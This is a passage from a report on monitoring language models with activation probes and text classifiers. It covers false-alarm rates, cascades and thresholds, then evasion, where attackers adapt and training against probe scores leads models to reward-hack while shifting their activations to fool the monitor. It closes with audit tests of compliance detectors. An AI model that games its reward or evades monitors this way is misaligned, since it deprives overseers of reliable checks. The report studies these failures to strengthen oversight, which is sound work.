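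The result depends heavily on the invented base rate. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, 65% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Test sets usually contain far more harm than real traffic, which makes alarms look more reliable than they are. In the main test of the Iris Cyber Probe by Alfano and colleagues, 45% of the traces were harmful, as were about 93% of those that Iris flagged at its looser setting. With the same error rates and one harmful trace in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the flagged traces would be harmful.

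False alarms make up a smaller share of flags when the target is common. Customers often give their names and addresses, so most flags from Goodfire's filter for personal information may well be correct. Its F1 score of 96% in testing implies that at least 92% of its flags were correct, although that share would be lower for messages where personal information is rarer.

### Adding a second stage

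A cascade can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the 5,093 alarms go to a second monitor that confirms 95% of the real violations and clears 99% of the harmless exchanges. About 88 real alarms and 50 false ones remain. This means 64% of the remaining alarms are real, but recall falls from 93% to 88%.

Clearing 99% is optimistic, though, because the first monitor has already flagged every one of these harmless exchanges by mistake. If the second monitor clears only 80% of them, 1,000 false alarms remain and 8% of alarms are real. A second monitor therefore helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, as a text monitor tends to when paired with a probe.

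Anthropic's cascade had an escalation rate of 5.5% and a refusal rate of 0.05%. If both rates use the same unit, only about one escalation in 110 ended in a refusal, so nearly all the escalations were presumably false alarms.

The two-threshold cascade by Kramár and colleagues gives less protection against confident mistakes, because a harmless prompt that scores above the upper threshold stays flagged without being sent to Gemini for a second check. At one good setting, the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini.

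### Tokens, chunks and sessions

A false positive rate per token can look negligible and still mean frequent interruptions. If a probe wrongly fires on one harmless token in 100,000, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless 10,000-token sessions with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

The median trace in the Iris test has about 19,200 tokens, which would raise the share to 17%. A session of a million tokens would almost certainly trigger an alarm.

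Real errors are correlated, because neighbouring tokens usually concern the same thing. If the false alarms came in runs of 100 tokens, the same rate per token would affect only about 0.1% of 10,000-token sessions. Developers can't reliably convert a rate per token into a rate per session, so they have to measure the rate per session directly.

The figures for Iris show how much the unit matters. The table gives four false positive rates for the same probe at its looser setting, which is meant to flag at most 5% of harmless traces.

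| Unit | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Harmless chunks in harmless traces | 0.80% |
| Harmless chunks in all traces | 10.83% |
| Harmless traces in the main test | 5.44% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% |

The second rate is so high because Iris often flags chunks labelled harmless in sessions that also contain harm, and some of those labels are probably wrong. The third is higher than the first because a trace has many chunks and one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole trace. The figures imply about 13 scored chunks per harmless trace, so if errors were independent, about 10% of these traces would have contained at least one. The actual share was about half that, so the errors were concentrated in relatively few traces.

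### Refusals on Anthropic's traffic

Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's cascade in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic alongside the safeguards already in use. They compared its flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% Anthropic had reported for its original classifiers. Per million queries, those rates would mean 500 refusals instead of 3,800.

Their own comparison of four systems gives a refusal rate of 0.073% for the previous generation of classifiers. By that figure, the new system reduced refusals by about a third rather than seven eighths. Different traffic, thresholds or classifier versions could explain the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%.

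The probe let the safeguards run with much less compute and helped them stop more attacks, but two of Anthropic's intermediate systems that used only text classifiers had even lower refusal rates, of 0.038% and 0.036%.

A flag rate includes correct refusals as well as mistakes. If harmful queries are very rare, correct refusals add little to the total, so the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. The flag rate doesn't measure recall, and a monitor that misses every harmful query because it never fires has a flag rate of zero.

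If errors were spread evenly, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries a year would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and a 98% chance at 0.38%. In practice, errors are not spread evenly, and a person who asks about recipes and holidays may never be refused.

### The price of a stricter threshold

When Alfano and colleagues lowered their target false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% of harmless validation traces, Iris's recall on harmful chunks fell from 93.1% to 65.0%. Recall on whole traces fell less, from 94.1% to 80.2%, because one flag anywhere in a trace is enough to catch it. The stricter setting may be good enough for deciding which accounts to review, but it is much less suitable for stopping individual commands, because about a third of the harmful chunks would get through.

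The burden of false alarms also depends on where the traces come from. Reflection AI used its own synthetic attacks and traces from deployments. It also used data from two outside suppliers, with agent sessions from Gray Swan and single-turn security conversations from Handshake. The coding sessions come from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents.

| Source | Harmful traces caught at 5% | Harmful traces caught at 1% | Harmless traces flagged at 5% | Harmless traces flagged at 1% |
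|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks | 97.8% | 92.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Deployments | 92.5% | 72.7% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| Gray Swan | 89.8% | 77.0% | 19.3% | 1.8% |
| Handshake | 98.1% | 93.2% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| Ordinary coding (SWE-chat) | – | – | 0.56% | 0.09% |

Under the stricter setting, Iris misses only slightly more synthetic attacks but many more of the harmful traces from deployments, over a quarter in all. A developer who tested only on synthetic attacks would badly underestimate this increase. The 19.3% for Gray Swan has a standard error of almost nine percentage points, but even half that rate would be far above the rate for ordinary coding.

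If one deployment trace in 1,000 were harmful, moving from the strict setting to the loose one would catch about 198 more violations per million traces and raise about 56,000 more false alarms, or roughly 280 for each extra violation caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is and what the system does after an alarm.

Kramár and colleagues made a similar judgement when they set their thresholds, giving the false positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5, partly because attacks are so rare. These weights apply to rates rather than numbers of cases, so they don't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one missed attack. If one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, using them would mean accepting up to 10,000 false alarms to catch one more attack. That is reasonable when a false alarm only sends a prompt to another model,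 but hard to defend when it blocks somebody's work.

### Why near misses are the fair test

A probe can show a low false positive rate simply because the harmless text it was tested on looks nothing like an attack. If it detects only the topic of cybersecurity, it will pass a test made up of recipes and spreadsheets but flag the legitimate work of every defender. Near misses are harmless texts that share an attack's subject and vocabulary but not its purpose, so they test whether the probe can make the distinction the policy requires.

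Kramár and colleagues measured both false alarms and missed attacks. The harmless inputs they tested include requests to review code for flaws and conversations that seem to be building towards an attack but never reach one.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts | Near-miss short prompts | Ordinary long prompts | Near-miss conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
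| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% | 13.1% |

On short prompts, these monitors flagged near misses about 10 to 50 times as often as ordinary requests. The text monitors were not generally better on near misses, and Flash flagged about twice as many as the selected probe did. A capable language model can evidently also mistake a defender for an attacker.

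Developers need to test a monitor on both near misses and a sample of ordinary traffic. The near misses help them find out what the monitor has learned, and the ordinary traffic lets them estimate how many alarms it will raise in a day. For example, GAVEL flagged almost none of its near misses but nearly 9% of the broader UltraChat conversations.

The examples should also come from outside the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a post on classifiers for malicious prompts, calls testing on unseen data more important than the choice of model or training data. It uses 18 public datasets, which include ordinary business requests and several kinds of attack, and warns that excellent test results can hide complete failure in production.

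### Why thresholds drift

A threshold produces a given false positive rate only on the traffic used to set it. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. Both rates were below 0.1%, but one was almost twice the other.

A change in who uses the model can have the same effect. Suppose 1% of a company's harmless sessions are security work resembling the Handshake conversations, and the rest are ordinary coding. At the looser setting, Iris would flag about 0.65% of all harmless sessions. If security work grew to 10% of the total, the rate would rise to about 1.5%, even with the same model, probe and threshold.

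Longer prompts can also raise the false alarm rate. One of Google DeepMind's linear probes, which takes the highest value of a moving average, flagged 1.0% of ordinary short prompts but 13.6% of ordinary long ones at the same threshold. A company that extends its model's context window may therefore have to recalibrate its monitors.

The flag rate alone does not show what has changed, so a shift in it is not enough reason to adjust the threshold. Alfano and colleagues mention October 2026, when language models found critical flaws in foundational software and cyberattacks increased. In such a month, attackers presumably send more harmful requests and defenders send more near misses, and both raise the flag rate. Raising the threshold to restore the usual rate would make the monitor less sensitive when attacks were more common.

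Reviewers have to read a sample of the flagged exchanges to tell these causes apart. Finding missed violations is much harder. In the example with ten million exchanges, the monitor misses seven harmful ones, so reviewers would have to read about 1.4 million unflagged exchanges to find one by random sampling. Developers can look for misses more efficiently with test attacks or a second monitor, but neither gives a reliable estimate of recall on real traffic. Users also complain about false alarms, while successful attackers have no reason to complain, so a company that adjusts its thresholds in response to feedback will tend to set them too high.

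### When text monitors raise fewer false alarms

Alfano and colleagues compared Iris with text monitors on isolated security requests, using 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless ones from a test of whether models refuse legitimate security questions. At the stricter setting, Iris caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 15 of the harmless ones. GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and wrongly flagged two.

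That difference matters a lot when most requests are harmless. Among 10,000 isolated security requests, 100 of them harmful, Iris would raise about 68 real alarms and 198 false ones. GLM-5.3 Flash would raise about 62 real alarms and 27 false ones, so 70% of its alarms would be real, compared with 25% for Iris.

Iris had the highest AUROC on the same requests, at 0.962, because AUROC covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half the harmless requests. When the researchers counted only false positive rates up to 10%, all three text monitors scored higher than Iris, although some differences were small. A company that chose its monitor by AUROC could therefore choose the wrong one for this job.

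The most likely reason is that Iris was trained mainly on long agent sessions, and an isolated request has no history for it to use. The text monitors also had the written policy in their prompts, which may help with types of requests that are rare in Iris's training data.

The text monitors also flagged fewer of the 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. At the looser setting, the three monitors flagged zero, one and three sessions, while Iris flagged about 18. This comparison is less direct, because the text monitors normally judged each session as a whole, with thresholds set for that purpose. Iris gave a score after every token, so it had many more chances to raise a false alarm.

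On security-related agent sessions, the order was reversed. At the stricter setting, Iris caught 80.2% of harmful traces, compared with 73.3% for GLM-5.3 Flash and 64.9% for Kimi K3, and it flagged slightly fewer harmless traces than either. Kimi K3 did worse partly because the text monitors gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100. Many traces had the same score, so no threshold came close to the 1% target, and Kimi K3 flagged only 23 harmless validation traces, compared with 38 for Iris. More finely graded scores might have improved Kimi K3's recall.

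### Who pays, and for which action

False alarms mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden activity. For a cyber monitor, these are security staff who look for flaws before attackers find them. For Anthropic's weapons classifiers, they are chemists and biologists, since the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Clinicians probably face the same problem, for example when a toxicologist treating a patient asks how a nerve agent affects the body, although it is harder to say how often.

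An average flag rate can hide a heavy burden on a small group of users. Suppose a system flags and refuses 0.05% of all queries, and every refusal falls on scientists in sensitive fields, who send 1% of the queries. The system would then refuse 5% of the scientists' queries, or an average of one a day for someone who sends 20 a day.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately accept some of this burden. Their overall measure of error counts a false positive on a near miss one twenty-fifth as much as one on an ordinary prompt, and they set the thresholds without any near misses in the validation data. This protects the large majority of users but leaves defenders with most of the errors. Identity checks, such as Anthropic's programme for security professionals, can help defenders who apply and qualify, but they do less for a student or a volunteer maintainer of free software.

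The acceptable false positive rate also depends on the enforcement action. Logging an alarm does not interrupt the user, but the company may then keep a private conversation for longer. Escalating an alarm to another model takes some computation, but escalating it to a person is far more expensive. Reviewing the 5,093 alarms in the first example at five minutes each would take about 420 hours. Reviewers who find that 98% of the alarms are harmless may also start to dismiss the rest too quickly. Staff would also have read the conversations of about 5,000 innocent people.

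Blocking needs a much lower false-alarm rate because each false alarm immediately disrupts what the user is doing. A chatbot user may have to reword a question. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database could leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had refused at the start. Suspending an account is even more serious, and a single probe score is poor grounds for it.

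A company can set a different threshold for each of these actions. Using the phishing probe from the worked example, it could log exchanges that score above 0.5, send those above 2 to a text monitor, and block without further checks only those above 4. The genuine password-reset email, which scored 0.9, would then only be logged. The staff notice on how to spot phishing, at 2.9, would go to the text monitor, and only the phishing email in plain English, at 4.1, would be blocked outright. The phishing email inside a short story, at −0.3, would still trigger none of these actions.

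## Evasion: what happens when someone optimises against the monitor

Error rates on recorded traffic describe a monitor that nobody is trying to beat. In use, people reword a request when the monitor blocks it, and training can change the model itself in response to the monitor's scores. How fast recall falls depends largely on how much the other side can learn about the monitor:

- A user of a hosted model sees only the replies. A blocked answer shows that the attempt failed, but not what the probe's score was.
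- A party that holds both the model's weights and the probe can compute the score for any input, as often as it likes.
- A training process that uses the probe's scores adjusts the model over thousands of answers, and can produce evasion that nobody intended.

### Whether a harmful task needs the pattern

A model has to work out what a request means however the user words it, so internal states may be harder to disguise than text. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that it would be hard to run a tax scam without activating elements such as "making a threat", because suppressing the threat would undermine the scam. They did not test this against anyone trying to suppress the elements, and leave that to future work.

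The argument needs three premises:

1. The model cannot do the harmful task without representing a certain concept.
2. Whenever the model represents that concept, a certain pattern appears in its activations.
3. The probe's score is high whenever that pattern is present, whatever else the activations contain.

The first is plausible for extortion, which requires a threat by definition, but less plausible for phishing, since a phishing email can be identical to a legitimate one. The third is doubtful for most probes, because a probe can rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as the presence of question marks.

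The phishing probe in the worked example computes the score 2a − b, where a and b are the first two numbers in the activation. Suppose the model needs only a to write a phishing email, and b happened to be lower in the phishing examples. The flagged token had a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, for a score of 2.5. If b rose to 3, the score would fall to 0, below the threshold of 0.5, and the model could still write the same email.

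A high AUROC cannot rule this out, because b helps separate the examples. A better test is to remove the pattern from the activations and see whether the model can still do the task. If it can, the task does not need the pattern. Failure would give the premise some support, at least for that model and the tasks tested.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on conversations disguised to fool a text monitor. Under one kind of disguise, GPT-4's recall fell to 12% for reinforcing delusions and 15% for election propaganda, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. This is decent evidence that activations change less than wording does. But the disguises targeted the text monitor, so the test does not show how well GAVEL would work against someone trying to keep GAVEL's scores low.

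### People who see only the replies

Anthropic ran the most extensive published test of a probe against people who adapt their attacks. It paid outside red-teamers to try to get weapons information out of a guarded model, with rewards of up to $35,000. The red-teamers could revise an attack whenever the system blocked it. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

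| Safeguard | Uses a probe? | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for input and output | No | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | No | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | No | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe followed by a text classifier | Yes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

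Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. This is strong performance for a system that takes so little compute to run.

It is less clear that the probe made the system harder to beat. If the system had been exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, red-teamers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. The guarded models, the questions and the rewards also differed between some of the tests. The probe and the text classifier worked together, so the result is little evidence of how well either would have done alone.

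Bounty programmes can also miss attacks that specialists would find. Nobody in the programme for the cascade of two text classifiers found an attack that got answers to every question at the required level, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Even a successful disguise may give the attacker a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without a disguise, but 49% and 32.3% under two disguises that had worked against the oldest of the four systems. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under one disguise and 15% under the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less. Both disguises were aimed at text classifiers, so disguises that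 fool a probe could reduce accuracy by quite a different amount.

Reflection AI tested the Iris Cyber Probe on recorded attacks. The security company Gray Swan had used an automated agent called Shade to attack Beam with no probe running. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks and counted an attack as blocked if Iris flagged it by the end of the model's response. At the looser setting, Iris reduced the success rate across all attempts from 8.27% to 0.56%. Most flags came before the model began its answer.

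Iris therefore caught about 93% of the successful attacks, but it still missed at least one for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours that Shade attempted. Before monitoring, Shade had at least one success for 77 of them. The 16 remaining behaviours are less reassuring than the 93% catch rate because an attacker may need only one success. If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance of succeeding, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once.

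Persistence helped against Beam's other defences. Reflection AI's own red-teaming agent got past them on half of 100 harmful objectives within 30 queries each, and on 84% within 256.

Shade received no feedback from Iris, so the replay does not measure how well the probe would work against an attacker who adapted to it. A fair test would run the attacks again with Iris switched on and let the attacker respond to each block. Such tests may become easier to run, since Kramár and colleagues report early success in automating adaptive red-teaming.

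### Someone who holds the weights and the probe

A company can limit how many attempts a user makes and suspend an account that keeps triggering the monitor. Neither measure works against someone with a private copy of the model and the probe. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people can optimise models to evade probes, and finds that models already have some control over their activations when prompted.

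Someone who runs a private copy of a model can leave the probe out, so evasion matters mainly when another party relies on the probe's score. For example, a company might accept a customer's retrained version of a model because the probe still gives it low scores. Those scores are weak evidence, since the customer could have trained the model to produce them. This is a reason to keep the probe's weights secret, although secrecy makes the probe harder for outsiders to check.

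### Arguments over probe scores in training

A developer with a good probe for cheating or deception will be tempted to train the model to score lower on it. They can do this in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they can reduce the reward for each flagged answer, which makes unflagged answers more likely. Or they can add the score to the loss, the quantity that training reduces directly. Training then calculates how each of the model's weights affects the score, so it acts on the activations much more directly.

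The main argument against both is that the developer loses an independent check. If the probe's score falls during training, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may be cheating in a way the probe no longer detects. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its chain of thought for problems, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check activations, but one who trains on activations has little left to check.

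Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, takes this concern seriously in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) but argues for more research on training with internals. Some goals are easier to specify using internals, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model knowing it is being watched. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow scores based on behaviour but forbid scores based on internals.

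Nanda also argues that training tends to take the easiest route to a high reward. The risk of evasion therefore depends on the task as well as on the probe. If fooling the probe is the only way to earn a high reward, the probe has to be very robust, but if honest work also earns a good reward, fooling the probe only has to be harder than working honestly.

One person who replied to the post expects companies to adopt any method that seems to cure cheating unless someone has already shown that it hides the cheating instead. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily test for this. That seems right for small open models, but less so for the largest models, whose internals outsiders usually cannot see.

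### What happened in training

The most encouraging early result comes from Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, to correct or withdraw its own doubtful claims. Probes rated each correction by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. The new model therefore could not improve its score by rearranging its own activations without changing what it wrote.

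The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Much of that reduction came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, and the trained model alone produced only 10% fewer. The number of checkable claims per answer barely changed, from 63.6 to 63.4, so the reduction did not come from saying less. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the task was easier than evading the probes, but warn that more training could change this.

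In November, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) reported much worse results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, on programming problems where it could also earn full marks by cheating. The probe read the activations of the model in training rather than those of a frozen copy. Even when they penalised each flagged answer, most runs ended in cheating, whether the monitor was a probe or a text monitor.

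The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first settled on kinds of cheating that the probe had always been bad at recognising. Once cheating was common, the model's activations also shifted, so the probe gave an answer a lower score than it would have given the same text in the original model. The researchers had based their probe on the Google DeepMind design, so a good architecture was not enough to prevent this.

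A simple calculation helps to explain why predictable errors do so much damage. A cheating answer earned 3.5 points, and a flag cost 3. An honest attempt earned 0.5 for code that ran and another 3 if it was correct, which happened about 35% of the time. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the expected rewards were

cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

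Honesty earns more points on average than cheating as long as the monitor catches more than 75% of the cheating. A real monitor might catch 90% overall but only half of one particular kind. That kind would earn 2 points on average, so training would favour it. If the monitor's errors were random, every kind of cheating would be equally likely to be caught.

Wong and colleagues tested artificial monitors whose answers were correct except for random errors. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these monitors did at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate before training. A developer who chooses a monitor for training by its accuracy on stored examples may therefore choose a poor one.

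Stronger penalties reduced cheating but encouraged evasion. At the most extreme setting, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs, while the probe's scores fell. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them prevented the shift in activations. But the model could still learn the kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start.

A probe trained on examples from three earlier runs suppressed cheating both when the researchers repeated those runs and in seven new ones. In the new runs, however, the activations shifted about as much as they had with the ordinary probe. The monitor was becoming less reliable, and a developer who looked only at the low rate of cheating would have missed this.

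Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, found that scores prevented cheating more reliably when used in the reward than in the loss. They built their monitor on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, before the model had learned to cheat. Cheating stayed near zero in all three runs that used the scores in the reward, but all three runs that put penalties from linear probes directly into the loss eventually failed. By the end, those probes missed the cheating at their original thresholds, and the researchers did not test whether new thresholds would have helped.

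This fits the view that a penalty in the loss puts more pressure on activations than a penalty in the reward, but it does not mean that penalising through the reward is safe. Wong and colleagues saw activations shift under reward penalties alone, and ran each experiment ten times. The two projects also used different models and monitors, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most.

### Combining, retraining and holding back monitors

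Combining monitors that make different mistakes, as Anthropic does, is the defence with the best support in deployment. However, the evidence that its probe and text classifiers make different mistakes comes from stored attacks that nobody had optimised against the pair. If either monitor can block an answer, an attacker has to get past both, but in a cascade getting past the probe is enough.

Combining several probes seems to help less. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports only modest gains from using an ensemble in training. Fitting a new probe after training often brought accuracy back to a similar level, which suggests that the information was still in the activations but had moved.

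Retraining the probe after the model's training ends therefore looks promising, if someone has labelled examples of the new behaviour. Retraining it repeatedly during the model's training is riskier. Nanda expects this to push the model to become hard to probe at all, whereas a model trained against one fixed probe only has to evade that probe. A commenter objects that if a new probe worked after the first shift, there is no clear reason to expect another new probe to fail after the next. Nobody in the exchange had data to settle the point.

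Developers can also keep some monitors out of training and use them only to check the result. Some evidence suggests this works when the training does not push the model to evade the monitor. After ordinary reinforcement learning made GPT-OSS-20B cheat often, Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested their monitor, which had played no part in that training, on 553 responses. It flagged every cheating answer and wrongly flagged 14 others, ten of which contained passages related to cheating.

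A held-out monitor is less reliable if it resembles the one used in training. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the text monitor used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other language models not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. All four models may have had similar weaknesses, so a held-out monitor should probably be a different type from the one used in the reward.

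Keeping a monitor out of training also takes careful engineering. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and this was at least the second such incident. A similar mistake could happen with probe scores, so a company that relies on a held-out probe needs records of which scores entered training.

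## What outsiders can check

Outsiders have to take a company's word for how it trained and used a probe unless they can inspect its records. Suppose a company announces that it stops its model from helping with phishing by monitoring the model's internal states. An auditor would have to verify five things before relying on that claim.

| What to verify | How it could be wrong | Access the auditor needs |
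|---|---|---|
| The rule's text | The formula differs from the published wording, or covers more than the policy | The policy, the formula and the list of features |
| Each feature means what its label says | "Asks for a password" responds to any mention of passwords | Scores for thousands of texts that the auditor chooses |
| The verdict depends on the rule | The detector flags whatever sounds bad | A test copy of the system in which the auditor can change the rule |
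| The probe runs on the deployed model at the stated threshold | The company has updated the model, raised the threshold or left some servers out | The serving software and its settings, or a technical proof |
| The logs are complete | Some exchanges are missing or altered | The logs and an independent record to compare them with |

The first check needs only documents, and it would have caught the mismatch in GAVEL's phishing rule.

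The second check requires many scores but not the model's weights. If a probe flags none of n harmless exchanges, the auditor can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below 0.05% would therefore take about 6,000 harmless exchanges with no flags. The auditor should write or collect these exchanges independently, because the company may have trained the probe on any set it supplies.

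### Deleting the rule

Many detectors fail the third check. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that judge whether a case breaks a written rule. In one example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company kept it for 400. A detector correctly flags this case, but it still does so when the researchers replace the rule with an unrelated one or remove it, which they call rule blindness.

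The researchers' own detector is a difference-of-means probe that can work with as few as ten labelled pairs of examples. They tested it on cases from 20 areas, including data protection, finance and online platform policies. Each text contained a rule and a scenario. They then changed the rule in several ways and refitted the probe each time.

| Text given to the probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
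| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 |
| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a shuffled rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from another area | 0.955 |
| Correct rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

None of the three changes to the rule significantly lowered the score in any of the 20 areas. Deleting the rule also made almost no difference on four larger models.

This test shows only that the probe did not need the rule. If every scenario sounds clearly lawful or unlawful, a lawyer could also label most of them without reading the rule. To find out whether a detector uses a rule when it matters, an auditor needs cases in which the rule decides the answer.

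### Two rules crossed with two scenarios

Sadhu and colleagues built 200 sets of such cases. One set concerns a bank's checks on dormant accounts. The bank may use a simplified procedure if the balance is below a limit that depends on the type of account.

| Rule | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of $1,000 for retail and $5,000 for institutional accounts | Violation | Allowed |
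| Limits of $5,000 for retail and $1,000 for institutional accounts | Allowed | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with a violation and once without. A detector therefore has to find the account type in the scenario, look up its limit in the rule and compare two numbers. Software sets the correct answers by making the same comparison, so they do not depend on anyone's judgement. A classifier that only counts words scores exactly 0.5, as expected.

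The table shows how several detectors did on these cases. The last column gives the share of sets in which the detector got all four answers right.

| Detector | AUROC | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' probe, as fitted on the earlier cases | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.67 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.54 | 1.0% |
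| Llama 3.1 8B, answering at once | 0.51 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning step by step | 0.85 | 74.4% |

Random guessing would get all four answers right in one set out of 16, or 6.25%. A detector that ignores the rule gives the same verdict in both rows of a column, so it always gets exactly two answers right and never completes a set. The scores near zero are therefore what we would expect from detectors that ignore the rule.

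Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are text classifiers with fixed safety categories. They never receive the rule, so their failure reflects the limits of their intended use. The other detectors' results are more damaging because those detectors did receive the rule.

Step-by-step reasoning was the clear exception. The model that failed when it had to answer at once did well when it could work through the case first. This test was small, with one prompt and a sample of 40 sets. (A rate of 74.4% matches 29 of 39, so one set seems to have dropped out.) Reasoning also took more computation. Sadhu and colleagues say the result proves the task is solvable, but not that reasoning is required.

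In a cascade, the probe could therefore pick out suspicious cases and pass them to a reasoning model, which would apply the rule. However, the probe would probably not escalate a violation that sounds ordinary, such as a simplified check on a dormant account with $2,500.

### A guard that cites the right clause

Latent Policy Guard (LPG) is a four-billion-parameter text monitor that takes a case and a list of policies as input. Sadhu and colleagues gave it 200 violations from their crossed cases, each with the policy it broke and four irrelevant ones. LPG flagged 182. The researchers then changed the list and counted how many verdicts changed.

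| Change to the list of policies | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Add more irrelevant policies | 2.7% |
| Replace the broken rule with one that permits the act | 7.1% |
| Put the same policies in a different order | 7.5% |
| Remove the broken rule | 44.5% |

LPG correctly cited the position of the broken rule 91–95% of the time, but reversing that rule's meaning changed no more verdicts than reordering the list did. Removing the rule did change almost half the verdicts, so "blindness" is slightly too strong a word. LPG's verdicts seem to depend on whether the list contains a relevant rule, but only a little on the rule's content.

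These results show that a citation next to a verdict is poor evidence, even though it looks like what an auditor wants. Auditors should ask for the swap test instead.

An auditor can't use the swap test on the probes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI train from a written policy, because those probes do not receive a rule when they run. The auditor could instead test them on pairs of similar exchanges, one that violates the policy and one that doesn't. After a policy change, the auditor could also check whether the retrained probe gives different verdicts on the affected cases.

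### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

A company's detector could do well on some public benchmarks without using the policy. Sadhu and colleagues examined seven benchmarks for compliance with rules and found that a word-counting classifier could solve four of them without seeing the policy. It scored an AUROC of 0.982 on DynaBench, 0.957 on AIReg-Bench, which human experts labelled, and about 0.90 on OmniCompliance and SafePyramid. A fifth benchmark was borderline. Only FlexBench and IFEval could show whether a detector did more than pick up on vocabulary.

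The cases for the rule-deletion test came from OmniCompliance. Each published case includes the outcome, such as "fined EUR 725,000 for privacy violations". Removing that field lowered the probe's score only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the text also reveals the answer. A direction for positive and negative sentiment, fitted on film reviews, scored 0.914 on the same cases. The researchers had decided in advance that their probe should clearly beat every such simple method in at least 12 of the 20 areas, but it did so in 11.

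The problem probably comes from how people build these collections. If a writer knows that a case is a violation before describing it, the description tends to sound like one.

A word-counting classifier can do well on a benchmark by exploiting a shortcut without being a useful monitor. On DynaBench, the classifier did well when trained on some test cases and tested on the rest, but it was near chance when trained on the benchmark's separate training data. LPG's AUROC on DynaBench was 0.913 with no policy, 0.681 with the correct policy and 0.687 with an unrelated one. A buyer who saw only the first number might conclude that LPG applies policies well.

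An auditor can easily guard against this by asking for a word counter's score alongside the detector's on the same cases. Sadhu and colleagues have released their crossed cases, but developers could now train on them, so it would be better for auditors to write new ones.

### Why a formula cannot ignore its own rule

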